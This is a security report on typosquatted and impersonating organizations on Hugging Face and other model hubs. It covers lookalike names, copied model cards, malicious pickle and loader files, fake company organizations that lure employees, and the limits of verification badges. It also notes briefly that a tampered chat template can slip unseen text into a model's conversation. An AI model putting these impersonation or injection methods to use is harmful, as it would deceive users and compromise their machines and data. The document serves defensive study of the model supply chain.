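# Typosquatted and Impersonating Organizations on Hugging Face and Other Model Hubs

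## How model hubs name and deliver models

A model hub is a website where people publish trained AI models for others to download. The largest is Hugging Face, run by a US company of the same name. As on code-sharing sites, anyone can open an account, upload files and write the page that describes them. This lets a stranger open an account under a name close to a known laboratory's, copy the laboratory's page and offer altered files. How well the impersonation works depends on how the hub names models, where the text on a model's page comes from, and what a user's software does with the downloaded files.

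Hugging Face hosts too many models for anyone to know them all. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026, each consisting of one published model's files and web page. The figure was a little over 60,000 when Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) wrote *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*. Downloads are concentrated in a small share of these models. Hugging Face (2026) reported that it had 13 million users in 2025 and that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each. An impostor therefore has few names worth copying, and a fake repository is hard to notice among so many others.

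*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compared Hugging Face with its competitors ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. Other competitors include TensorFlow Hub, the ONNX Model Zoo and Ollama, which serves people who run models on their own computers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found Hugging Face models in the catalogs of Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns. Customers of these services can therefore run a model uploaded to Hugging Face without visiting Hugging Face itself.

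### Who may take a name

A model's address on Hugging Face has two parts, as in `google-bert/bert-base-uncased`. The namespace, before the slash, is the name of the user or organization that owns the repository, and the model's name follows the slash. An organization on Hugging Face is a shared account presented as a company, laboratory or group.

Users and organizations share one pool of namespaces, and no two accounts can hold the same one. MaxwellMeyer, a user on Hugging Face's forum, had given a personal account the name of a company and then could not create an organization under that name, so staff had to rename the personal account. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) reports that registries of this kind limit the characters in a name and forbid duplicates but impose almost no other constraint. The repository name, which follows the slash, need only be unique within its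 own namespace, so anybody with an account can publish a repository called `bert-base-uncased`.

Opening that account is easy. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), the holder must be a person aged 13 or over or a registered legal entity, and anyone who opens an account for an organization declares that they have the authority to act for it. The terms also require accurate account details and forbid misleading content. Hugging Face can later remove an impostor's files or close the account for breaking these terms, but the impostor can still open it by making a false declaration. According to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*, a user creates an organization by filling in a form. The organization's display name can differ from the name in its address. In *Change organization name (case) and case-sensitive model paths*, an older forum thread, a user changed the "Organization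 name" field and found that new models still appeared under the old namespace.

The Debian project, which makes a widely used Linux operating system, ran into these rules in May 2025. Christian Kastner (2025) noticed an organization called `debian` on Hugging Face and asked on a Debian mailing list whether it belonged to the project. Kastner inferred that it had no link to the debian.org domain, since people registered with a debian.org address should have been able to join and Kastner could not. Kastner told the list that Hugging Face wanted to see a temporary organization with at least five members before the claim went further, and the project set one up as `DebianOrg`. Later that month, Kastner reported that Hugging Face had transferred the name. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the earlier holder meant any harm, but somebody else had been given the exact name of a well-known project,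 and the mistake was found because a member happened to look.

### What the page shows

The text on a model's page is its model card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* says the card is a file named README.md in the model's repository, so the uploader writes it. The card should describe the model's purpose, limitations, training and test results.

Much of what looks like the hub's own labelling comes from the same file. A block of metadata at the top of the card lists the licence, training datasets, test results and base model (the existing model this one derives from), and the hub turns those entries into links and panels on the page. An uploader who enters a famous base model gets a link to it. The editing form offers a menu of common licences and checks that the task label is valid, but neither confirms that the model has the scores or base model listed on the card.

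A person can therefore copy most of the page by copying one text file. They cannot copy the full address, because the hub forbids duplicates, but the address takes up only one line.

There is some evidence that a maker's name influences which models people choose. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 people who publish and reuse models on Hugging Face, and found that they commonly picked models from leading technology companies such as Google and Meta. Interviewees said these companies clean their training data carefully and make models that are easy to adapt. Twelve interviews from 2023 cannot show how people use the three million repositories hosted today, but they do show that experienced users treat a maker's name as a sign of quality, which gives impersonators a reason to use it.

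### What happens during a download

A user who wants Google's BERT, an older language model that many programs still rely on, can search the hub and open a page, or copy a line of code from a tutorial. In Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models, one line containing the model's address is enough to download and load it, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*.

The library sends `google-bert/bert-base-uncased` to the hub. If the owner has transferred the model to another account, the hub redirects the request to the new address. If no repository is found, the request fails. Otherwise, the client software downloads the files and keeps a copy on disk, which Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* calls caching. A configuration file from the repository determines what kind of neural network the library builds. The library first fills the network with random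 numbers, then replaces them with the downloaded ones, and the model is ready to use.

The hub has checked that the address exists, but it cannot check that the address belongs to the party the user had in mind. On the website, a careful reader might look for a verification badge, which the hub gives an organization after checking its link to an internet domain. But a person who pastes a line of code from a tutorial may never open the model's page, and Protect AI pointed out in *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that a program fetching a model cannot determine whether it comes from a verified organization. Protect AI sells tools for screening models, so it has an interest in the gap, but the point follows from the hub's design.

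A repository address with no version specified fetches the latest files, so an owner can publish something harmless, wait for people to inspect it, and replace it later. Every version of a repository has an identifier called a commit hash, and a user who includes the hash in the request gets that exact version every time. This protects only against later changes, since a hash copied from an impostor's repository will still deliver the impostor's files.

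Hugging Face scans every repository for malware but still advises users in its documentation to take care. Under its terms, users bear the risk of anything they download.

### What is in the files

Users mainly download a checkpoint, which is a saved set of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a large model has billions of them. Three file formats for storing weights are relevant here because they differ in what else a file can do to the computer that opens it.

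Pickle is the oldest of the three. It is a general method for saving objects in the programming language Python, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a leading library for building neural networks. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as numbers, and the computer may carry them out while opening the file. Security specialists had long known this, but many people in machine learning had not, according to *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* by EleutherAI, a research group that makes open models.

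Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to solve that problem by letting people share weights without sharing anything executable. It handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 (*Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). Düzgün notes that the loading software rejects a safetensors file if the blocks of numbers it declares do not fill the file exactly, which leaves no room at the end for anything else. Transformers loads the safetensors version of a model if the repository has one, but the uploader decides whether to include it.

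This protection keeps code out of the weights file, but it does not verify that the weights are the right ones. Someone can make a model give false answers on one topic by changing only numbers in the file, and the altered file will load just as the original does.

GGUF is the usual format for running language models on a personal computer, in programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. A GGUF file contains a header, a table of metadata, a list of the blocks of numbers in the file, and the weights, in that order. According to Düzgün, these programs read only the parts of the file that the header points to, so a GGUF file with extra data at the end still loads normally.

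The metadata of a GGUF file also holds a chat template, a script that the program runs before every reply to turn the conversation into the text the model receives. Programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, run the script in a restricted setting with no access to Python, which blocks the most direct ways of attacking the computer through it. But whoever writes the template can still add words to the conversation that the user never sees. Models in the other two formats also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, so a repository with safe weights can still contain a template that someone has tampered with.

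### Code that comes with the model

Some repositories also contain loading code, which can run on the user's machine when the model loads. Siddiq and colleagues explain that early neural networks consisted of standard layers, which a configuration file could describe in full. Newer designs often include parts that the standard library lacks, such as an unusual way of keeping track of word order, so their makers have to supply the code for those parts. Otherwise, every user would have to write it themselves.

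Transformers runs such code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. PyTorch Hub has a similar setting, `trust_repo`. Once the setting is on, the repository's Python files run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts, which on an ordinary computer can include reading private files and sending them elsewhere. Siddiq and colleagues analyzed around 45,000 repositories with custom code across their five hubs, and they use DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models, as their example of a model that loads this way. A request to turn the setting on is therefore not in itself a sign of fraud. But users who turn it on are trusting the repository's owner, which is risky if they don't know who the owner is.

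The setting does not cover code inside a pickle file, which reaches the machine by a separate route. In September 2026 the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, also described a flaw in how Transformers versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1 handled consent. Its notice was titled *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent check*. One function in the library saved a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for consent, and left it there if the user refused. Running the file still required consent, but a later load that the user did approve might pick up the leftover file. The center knew of no patch when it published the notice.

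### Typosquatting, namesquatting and impersonation

Typosquatting means registering a name that differs slightly from a known one, so that people mistake it for the original. In a 2023 demonstration, researchers used the name EleuterAI, which drops the "h" from EleutherAI.

Namesquatting means registering the exact name of a known organization that has not claimed it on the hub. Protect AI found a repository at `alshaya/mobilenet` that appeared to come from the Alshaya Group, a multinational retailer. Because such names contain no misspelling, the usual advice to read the address carefully does not help.

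Impersonation is the broadest of these terms. It means presenting a repository or account as another party's, whether through its name, page, branding or a combination of these. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues give the example of `facebook-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf`, which imitates a model that Meta publishes under `meta-llama`. The false namespace works because readers know that Meta used to be called Facebook, not because they make a typing error.

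Security writers do not consistently distinguish these terms. Protect AI uses "namesquatting" and "typosquatting" for the same tactic, and *ConfuGuard* uses its own term, "impersonation squatting", for imitating an owner's name.

Taking over a genuine namespace is a different attack from registering a lookalike name, because the attacker controls the correct address. Unit 42 found that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and receive the requests that old code still sends to it. These include requests for models that had moved to a new owner, which the hub redirected until someone registered the old name again. An attacker who steals an access token, the secret key that lets software act for an account, can likewise put files at the genuine address without registering anything.

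## How lookalike names are built

An impostor on Hugging Face can imitate a known name in two places, the namespace and the model's name. Many older software registries offer only one. PyPI, the main registry for Python software, lists a popular package as `requests`, with no owner's name in front. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues examined six registries and concluded that two-part addresses give an attacker "a larger naming surface to exploit".

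In their paper on the detection tool ConfuGuard, called TypoSmart in an earlier version of the paper, Jiang, Çakar and colleagues sort deceptive names by how attackers build them. They started with a taxonomy that Neupane and colleagues had drawn up for ordinary software packages, discussed it with security analysts at a partner company, and added four techniques. The table shows five of the older techniques and two of the additions, with examples from the ConfuGuard paper.

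| Technique | Original | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one character | `crypto` | `crypt` |
| Reordering the words | `python-nmap` | `nmap-python` |
| Using another spelling | `colorama` | `colourama` |
| Substituting a related term | `bz2file` | `bzip` |
| Merging the owner's name into the package's name | `@cicada/render` | `cicada-render` |
| Imitating the owner ("impersonation squatting") | `meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf` | `facebook-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf` |
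| Changing both halves ("compound squatting") | `@typescript-eslint/eslint-plugin` | `@typescript_eslinter/eslint` |

The other two additions involve web addresses inside Go package names and words typed after a command in npm, the JavaScript registry. Neither has an equivalent in a Hugging Face address. Only the `facebook-llama` example in the table comes from a model hub, and impostors on model hubs have also used methods the taxonomy does not list.

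### Changing a letter or two

The simplest lookalike names drop, add or swap a letter, as `EleuterAI` does by dropping the "h" from `EleutherAI`. In older registries, this catches people who mistype an installation command. Users of a model hub often click on a search result or copy an address, so a misspelled name there works only if they don't notice the error when they read it.

Several characters look alike in Hugging Face's font, including the digit 1 and the letter l, according to *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, a blog post by a security tester who has used malicious models in simulated attacks. An account called `meta-1lama` would be easy to mistake for `meta-llama`. The tester adds that the field changes so quickly that users have trouble telling organizations apart even without lookalike characters.

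The post suggests that Hugging Face check for misspellings by measuring edit distance (Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one name into another. Deleting the "h" turns `EleutherAI` into `EleuterAI`, so the distance between them is 1.

`Open-OSS`, the namespace of a malicious repository from May 2026, has an edit distance of 4 from `openai`, ignoring capitalization. Both names begin with "open", and changing "ai" to "-oss" takes two replacements and two insertions. A filter that flags any new namespace within a distance of 1 or 2 of a known one would catch `EleuterAI` but miss `Open-OSS`.

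Raising the limit to 4 would catch both, but it would also flag honest organizations such as OpenBMB, a Chinese group that publishes open models, whose name is only 3 edits from `openai`. It would still miss `facebook-llama`, which is 7 edits from `meta-llama`. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues give this pair as an example of names with related meanings that edit distance doesn't detect.

In a test in the earlier version of the paper, a limit of 4 caught 80% of 1,239 known lookalikes with almost no false alarms. But the lookalikes came from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, and the harmless pairs were unrelated names matched at random. A hub would have to distinguish impostors from legitimate names that closely resemble each other, which is much harder.

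Detecting lookalikes by spelling is even harder in the second half of the address, the model name. `DeepSeek-R1` and `DeepSeek-R2` differ by one character, as successive versions of a model often do. BERT and ALBERT, two well-known language models, differ by two. A filter strict enough to catch misspelled model names would also flag many ordinary releases.

### Namespaces that sound right

The impostor repository `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` copied the name of an OpenAI model exactly and put it under a different namespace. OpenAI released the official model, `openai/privacy-filter`, in late April as a tool for removing personal information from text (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls the repository a typosquat, but `Open-OSS` contains no spelling mistake, and hardly anyone would type it by accident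 when trying to type `openai`.

The false namespace was plausible because OSS is a common abbreviation for open-source software and OpenAI had already used it in the name of its gpt-oss models. A reader could mistake `Open-OSS` for OpenAI's account for open releases unless they knew that OpenAI publishes these models under `openai`.

The false name `facebook-llama` combines parts of two official Meta account names, `facebook` and `meta-llama`. Large companies split their models among several accounts, so an unfamiliar one is not obviously fake.

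Namesquatters can use a real organization's exact name. Protect AI found that they had taken the names of Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe, as well as the Alshaya Group. An exact copy has an edit distance of 0 from the real name, but a filter that compares new names only with existing accounts would miss it if the organization had no account.

A hotel chain's employees might look for its models on Hugging Face, though few other people would. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* describes how a tester created organizations named after companies and invited their staff through official Hugging Face emails. Other employees found the organizations and asked to join. Once employees uploaded models, the tester could read and change the files. The tester called this the most effective way they had found to get malicious models in front of people. This is one attacker's experience,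 reported without figures, but it suggests that an exact company name may be more dangerous to the company than to the public.

### Borrowing the model's name

Some impostors copy a model's name without imitating its owner's. `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny` takes its name from Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba publishes the official models under the account `Qwen`, but the namespace `MENXIANGYU` resembles neither name. Its edit distance from `Qwen` is 9, roughly typical of two unrelated names. The word "tiny" suggests a small version for people with less powerful computers.

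Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported on another set of Qwen2 fakes that Pluto Security had found. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a further case, at the address `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model`. Neither the organization name nor the model name imitates anything, so checking names could not have exposed the disguise.

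Adding a word to a well-known model's name can make an unknown namespace look natural. In November 2026 a new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Anyone familiar with model names would take this for the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, further trained by someone else. They would not expect to find it under Meta's namespace, so a stranger's account would raise no suspicion.

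The word "uncensored" has the same effect. Users take it to mean that somebody has removed a model's tendency to refuse requests, which the original laboratory would be unlikely to do. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) lists three malicious repositories from the account `timdedid` whose names combined this word with the name of a Qwen model, such as `timdedid/qwen3-cyber-UNCENSORED`.

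The same article lists `Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF`, whose name borrows from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model and from `huihui-ai`, another Hugging Face account, which labels its modified models "Huihui". "Abliterated" means that someone has edited the weights to suppress refusals, which `huihui-ai` is known for. With GGUF at the end, the name describes a converted copy of that account's work. Volunteers routinely publish such conversions under their own namespaces and keep the original name.

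In the earlier version of the ConfuGuard paper, the tool's search for lookalikes on Hugging Face skipped names that differed from the original in both the namespace and the model name, because the researchers thought these were unlikely to confuse many people. The `Mir2k` address casts doubt on that decision. It has a completely different namespace and an extra ending on the model's name, yet it looks just like an ordinary conversion.

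### Names of models that do not exist yet

An impostor can also use a name before the laboratory does. *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, by Or Peles of the security company JFrog, describes one case. People were waiting for a successor to DeepSeek-R1, the model that had made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous, and a repository called `dtonala/DeepSeek-R2` appeared to offer it. Loading the model installed XMRig, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency for someone else.

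JFrog's report is dated 23 July 2024, which must be wrong because it discusses the popularity of DeepSeek-R1, a model DeepSeek did not release until January 2025. The correct year may be 2025.

When a model is unreleased, users have no official page to compare with the fake, and a search for the exact name may turn up only the impostor. Peles thought people eager to try DeepSeek-R2 would be the most likely victims. Two clues could still have warned them. The fake was not under `deepseek-ai`, where DeepSeek publishes its models, and it came in the riskier PyTorch format, whereas Peles noted that DeepSeek uses safetensors.

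### Why a borrowed name looks normal

On a model hub, a repository that carries another party's model name is usually legitimate. People take a published model, train it further or convert it to another format, and keep the original name so that others know which model it came from. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 even requires anyone who distributes a model built with it to begin the new model's name with "Llama". The name of the malicious `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` also meets this requirement.

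Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, studied how people name models. They surveyed 2,213 paying users and members of organizations on Hugging Face, asking how model names differ from software names, what a good name should contain and how people notice a wrong one. They analyzed the answers of 108 active users. They also used GPT-4 to identify the parts of 14,296 model names, all from models with more than 50 downloads, and tested the method against 300 names they had labelled by hand.

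Of the 52 people who compared model names with package names, 88% saw a difference. The difference they cited most often was that a model's name includes more information about what is inside. The most popular packages on PyPI have names like `boto3` and `certifi`, which mean little to an outsider, while a popular model may have a name like `wav2vec2-large-xlsr-53-english`, which gives its design, size and language. Asked why the names differ, 18 of 37 respondents cited the practice of making new models by slightly changing earlier ones, and 18 cited the information people need when choosing a model.

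About 85% of the names in the sample included the model's architecture, or basic design. Architectures are usually named after the first model to use them, so "bert" or "llama" in a name may indicate only the model's design. The researchers sorted the parts of names into 12 categories, none of which was for the maker. They put the "Meta" in `Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct` under "other". By convention, then, the second half of an address describes the model and doesn't show who published the files.

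The sample of names dates from August 2023. Only about 5% of the people who received the survey gave usable answers, and most of those respondents had several years' experience, so newcomers may well read names differently. But the impostors of 2026 relied on the custom of reusing names, so it has plainly continued.

The survey also asked how people would notice that a name was wrong. Of the 52 who answered, 36 said they would read the model card or other information supplied with the model, 24 would inspect or run the model itself, and only 11 mentioned outside sources such as research papers and forums. The respondents were thinking mainly of honest errors, such as a model labelled with the wrong architecture, which the card can help reveal. The card is much less useful against an impostor, who writes both the name and the card and can easily make them agree.

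## Copied model cards, logos and organization profiles

A visitor who follows a lookalike name reaches a page that the impostor controls. The impostor can make it convincing by copying the real laboratory's public page for the same model.

Few visitors seem to study the page closely, so a model card probably doesn't have to survive much scrutiny. Before writing *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, the security tester Adrian Wood interviewed machine-learning engineers about how they choose models. Wood reported the results in *Red teaming with ML models*, published under the name 5stars217 (2023). The engineers search for a model that suits their problem, skim its card, then download it and see whether it works. According to Wood, they rarely have the time or the tools to look deeper first. Wood gives no numbers.

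### What an impostor can copy

The model card takes up most of the page, and an impostor does better to copy one than to write one, because a careful laboratory describes its model's design, test results and weaknesses in detail that an outsider would struggle to invent. An expert who checks a copied card against the laboratory's own paper will find that the details agree. This confirms that the card describes a real model, but not that the files on the page are that model.

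A fake organization page can also link to a laboratory's real paper or website without permission. A visitor who follows the link reaches the genuine site and may return to the fake page reassured. A link from the laboratory's website to the organization page is much better evidence that the page is genuine, because only the laboratory can put it there.

Anyone can copy a logo and reuse it, for example in an organization card, the description that appears on an organization's profile. Hugging Face's *Organization cards* explains that this card, like a model card, is a README.md file. Any member of the organization can write it in simple formatted text or, for a more customized design, in HTML. An impostor with basic web skills can therefore make the profile look much like a company's own site.

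The other details on a profile are no more reliable. One Hugging Face organization is labeled a "company" and lists its website as example.com, a domain reserved for examples. The only text on its organization card is "okkkk". Nobody is likely to mistake this account for a real business, but an impostor could enter a laboratory's name and web address in the same fields.

### The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

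The most fully documented public case of a copied page is `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, a malicious repository from May 2026. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes eight kinds of personal information from text, including names, addresses, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI dated the model's documentation 22 April 2026.

When OpenAI announced Privacy Filter, it stressed that the model was small enough to run on a user's own machine, so nobody had to send unfiltered text to a server. OpenAI published it on Hugging Face and GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others modify and redistribute it.

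Privacy Filter was a good model to imitate because it was new, it came from a famous company, and people expected to install it on their own computers. Because of its licence, a copy under another account was not suspicious in itself.

The AI security company HiddenLayer found that the attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. They kept the link to OpenAI's real documentation but changed one passage to tell readers to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux or a Mac. The supposed purpose, according to The Hacker News, was to set up the other software the model needed and then start the model. Pages for open-source software often include such instructions.

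A reader who compared the two model cards could have spotted the altered passage, but someone who found the fake page first had no particular reason to look for another.

The imitation continued after the victim ran `loader.py`, which first showed fake training output from a dummy model so that it looked like an ordinary model loader. Then a function whose name suggested that it checked the files for damage fetched a command from a public text-sharing website, where the attackers could change it without touching the repository.

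On Windows, the command started a chain of downloads that ended with a program that stole passwords and login cookies from browsers, Discord account data, cryptocurrency wallets, and file server logins. The program also took screenshots. A thief with a login cookie can sometimes enter an account without the password or the code that many sites send to a phone. The attack failed on Linux and Mac computers without showing an error.

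HiddenLayer's advice to victims became stricter as it learned more. In its first notice, on the afternoon of 7 May, it recommended that anyone who had run either file on Windows disconnect the computer from sensitive networks, change their passwords and run a full scan. By early the next day, it was advising them to wipe the computer before logging in to anything from it.

### Why the page mattered

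A computer became infected only after the victim ran a file, not from downloading the repository alone. If the victim wasn't already working with administrator rights, Windows also asked them to approve the change.

The usual protections against malicious models, the safetensors format and the `trust_remote_code` setting, could not help here because they do not affect a script that the user runs directly.

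Software that fetched the model automatically would have ignored the instructions on the repository's page, so the attack worked only on people who read them. The attackers persuaded these people mainly through the copied card. The repository's name and its place at the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes that were probably inflated, could bring visitors to the page. There they found an accurate description of a real OpenAI model, a link to a real OpenAI document, and instructions that appeared to come from the same source.

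How well it worked is unclear, since HiddenLayer does not report how many people ran the files.

### The accounts and servers behind it

Some of the accounts that had liked the fake page also followed a user called `anthfu`. HiddenLayer looked into this user and found six repositories, all uploaded on 24 April, two days after the date on OpenAI's documentation. They contained another version of `loader.py`, which worked in nearly the same way and fetched its command from the same address.

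The `anthfu` repositories were instead disguised mostly as volunteers' converted copies of models. Five of the six had "GGUF" in their names, as such copies usually do. One was `anthfu/supergemma4-26b-uncensored-gguf-v2`, and another had a long name describing it as a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus. The sixth, `anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro`, was named like an official DeepSeek release, but the account name did not resemble DeepSeek's.

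If the same people ran both accounts, they posed first as a hobbyist and two weeks later as a company. HiddenLayer gives no download figures for the six earlier repositories, so readers cannot compare how well the two disguises worked.

Weaker evidence suggests a connection to an attack on npm, the JavaScript registry. On 26 April, HiddenLayer saw one of the attackers' web domains distributing a different malicious program. That program contacted a server that the security company Panther had already linked to a malicious npm package called `trevlo`. According to The Hacker News, the package installed ValleyRAT, also known as Winos 4.0, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The Hacker News also reports that researchers attribute its use exclusively to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group.

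HiddenLayer described the campaigns as "possibly linked" and thought they were probably part of a larger operation against open-source software, but it did not name a culprit. Its caution seems right, because the link depends on shared servers, which different criminals can rent from the same supplier, and victims of the fake Privacy Filter received a separate data stealer.

### Discovery and removal

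HiddenLayer identified the malicious code on 7 May, reported the repository to Hugging Face and published its first notice while the page was still online. TokenFeed's *A privacy filter on Hugging Face was stealing data instead* credits a Reddit user with finding the malware and reporting it to Hugging Face and Microsoft, though HiddenLayer does not mention this.

Hugging Face's security team confirmed to HiddenLayer that the repository had broken Hugging Face's terms of service, and removed it. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reports that the linked malicious repositories were also removed. HiddenLayer kept its warning online because removal stops new downloads but doesn't protect people who already have the files.

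That brief confirmation appears to be Hugging Face's only public response, and OpenAI does not seem to have commented. Neither The Hacker News nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes either company.

### Company names in strangers' hands

Squatters were using company names on Hugging Face well before the Privacy Filter case. In 2024, while scanning more than 500,000 models there, Protect AI found accounts squatting on the names of Visa, SpaceX, Facebook and other companies. Several of the accounts hosted malicious code, and Protect AI described two repositories in detail.

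The first was `alshaya/mobilenet`, which seemed to be the Alshaya Group's copy of MobileNet, a small image-recognition model from Google. Its PyTorch weights file contained hidden code that, when someone loaded the file, collected the computer's environment variables and sent them to a server. These are settings that programs read from the operating system, and developers often store access keys for online services in them. Hugging Face's scanner showed no warning about the file.

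The second, `facebook-llama/custom_code`, posed as Meta and delivered its code through the `trust_remote_code` setting. Three of its Python files contacted a public request-logging service whenever someone used the model. The false name gave users a reason to turn the setting on, since they believed the code came from Meta. Other repositories from the same organization hid code in their weights files, as the Alshaya one did.

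The disguise had a flaw that visitors could have noticed in the list of files. The names of all three Python files ended in "glm", the name of a model family from the Chinese company Zhipu that is unrelated to Meta's Llama.

Protect AI does not identify the people behind these accounts, and some of them may have been security testers. Wood wrote in March 2024 that many of the malicious files then on Hugging Face probably came from testers and people seeking bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. Wood had recognized some of their own code in published articles about malicious models.

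Both of Protect AI's examples would fit this explanation. A web request is enough to prove that code has run on someone's computer, and Wood's 2023 post mentions environment variables as something a bounty hunter might collect as proof of access to sensitive data. But whatever the motive, a user who loaded the Alshaya file would have exposed their keys to a stranger. The finds therefore show that the method worked technically, but they are weaker evidence of how many criminals were using it at the time.

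### Employees who joined fake organizations

In 2023, Wood registered the names of companies that had no organization on Hugging Face, planning to use them to make malicious models look credible. Unexpectedly, engineers from those companies soon began asking to join the fake organizations. According to 5stars217, this happened repeatedly, with different companies.

In August 2023, Wood presented the work at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in a talk called *You sound … confused, anyways*. The organizations had no verification badge, but in Wood's experience this did not change how people behaved.

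By March 2024, Wood was also inviting employees through Hugging Face's own emails. Checking the sender, as people are usually advised to do, does not expose the fake organization, because the email really is from Hugging Face. Wood thought such an invitation looked far more official than a message from a stranger's Gmail account, but did not report how many people accepted.

Access to the employees' uploads lets an attacker copy private models or add malicious code to them. Wood pointed out that infecting a model the company already uses is much easier than persuading people to try an unfamiliar one. Having real employees as members probably also makes the organization more convincing to their colleagues, since its profile lists them.

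MITRE, a US nonprofit, also includes the case in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the entry, employees joined because the account's name matched or seemed to match their employer's, and they uploaded private models.

The entry retells Wood's story, so it is not independent confirmation. It also mixes what Wood did with what an attacker could have done next, such as searching the company's systems for other models.

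### Whether the route is still open

Wood suggested three changes that would make fake organizations harder to run. Invitations could come from the address of the person who sent them. Hugging Face could require the founder of an organization to have an email address at the matching company. It could also look for one person managing several organizations from the same browser session.

The first two changes do not appear in Hugging Face's instructions for organizations. In December 2024, Hugging Face said organizations could add members through an invitation link, individually, with emails in bulk, or by approving requests to join. A copy of the instructions from May 2026 still lists all of these and mentions no check that the founder works for the company in question. Hugging Face may well look for suspicious accounts without saying so publicly, so the third suggestion is harder to assess.

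Hugging Face prevents employees of some paying customers from accepting invitations to fake organizations. Its business plans offer single sign-on (SSO), which lets staff log in through their employer's own system. With the strictest version, Managed SSO, the employer owns the accounts and their holders cannot join any other organization. Managed SSO is part of the Enterprise Plus plan. The basic version, included in the cheaper Team and Enterprise plans, has no such restriction.

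Organizations that use single sign-on also cannot send ordinary invitation links, but an impostor can avoid this restriction by leaving single sign-on off.

Most companies therefore appear to be exposed to this kind of impersonation. The companies Wood imitated had no organization on Hugging Face, and a company without one has no managed accounts to protect its staff. Such a company could register its name first or, if a stranger already has it, ask Hugging Face to transfer it, as Debian did in 2025. In either case, an impostor could still register a close variant and invite the same employees.

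## What a verification badge proves

A company that holds its own name on Hugging Face can also apply for a verification badge. If Hugging Face approves, the word "Verified" appears on the organization's profile. Only Hugging Face can add the badge, while the organization controls the rest of the profile.

### How an organization gets the badge

The process starts with an internet domain, such as openai.com. In instructions from December 2024, Hugging Face told administrators to enter the domain under the Account tab of the organization's settings. Anyone with a matching email address could then join the organization. Kastner relied on this feature in the Debian case.

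Hugging Face then reviews the domain. In *Organization email domain pending verification*, KhalidF had just created an organization, and its verification was stuck on "pending". Someone replying for Hugging Face said that the company regularly reviews email domains and that the badge would appear soon if everything looked good, but didn't give details of what the reviewers check.

Hugging Face's documentation doesn't make clear whether an organization has to pay for the badge. *Advanced Security*, which covers features of the paid Team and Enterprise plans, describes a setting called User Approval. An organization with a verified domain can use it to require an administrator's approval for each new member with a matching email address. The next sentence reads, "This adds a verified badge to your organization page." If "this" refers to the setting, only paying customers can get the badge,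 but if it refers to the verified domain, organizations that don't pay might be able to get it too. Hugging Face was already using the same sentence in April 2025.

Profiles on Hugging Face suggest that the badge is not tied to a paid plan. The company's own profile has separate labels for its plan ("Team") and its domain ("Verified"). The *DeepSeek* and *Martinomics* pages have the "Verified" label but not "Team", and Martinomics has just one member and no public models. The forum reply mentioned paid plans only as a separate subject, and an August 2026 article by Hugging Face doesn't include the badge in its list of paid features. An organization might have earned the badge under a plan that later lapsed, but the simpler explanation is that free organizations can get it too.

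The plan labels are much weaker evidence of identity than a verification badge, though they are easy to mistake for a sign of it. An impostor could presumably get one the way startups do. According to the same article, startups can buy a Team plan online with a credit card and try the Enterprise features for as little as $20.

### What the domain check establishes

According to Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, an organization becomes verified by showing Hugging Face that it controls an associated web domain. Verification with the domain openai.com is strong evidence that the account belongs to OpenAI, since an outsider would have great difficulty passing the check.

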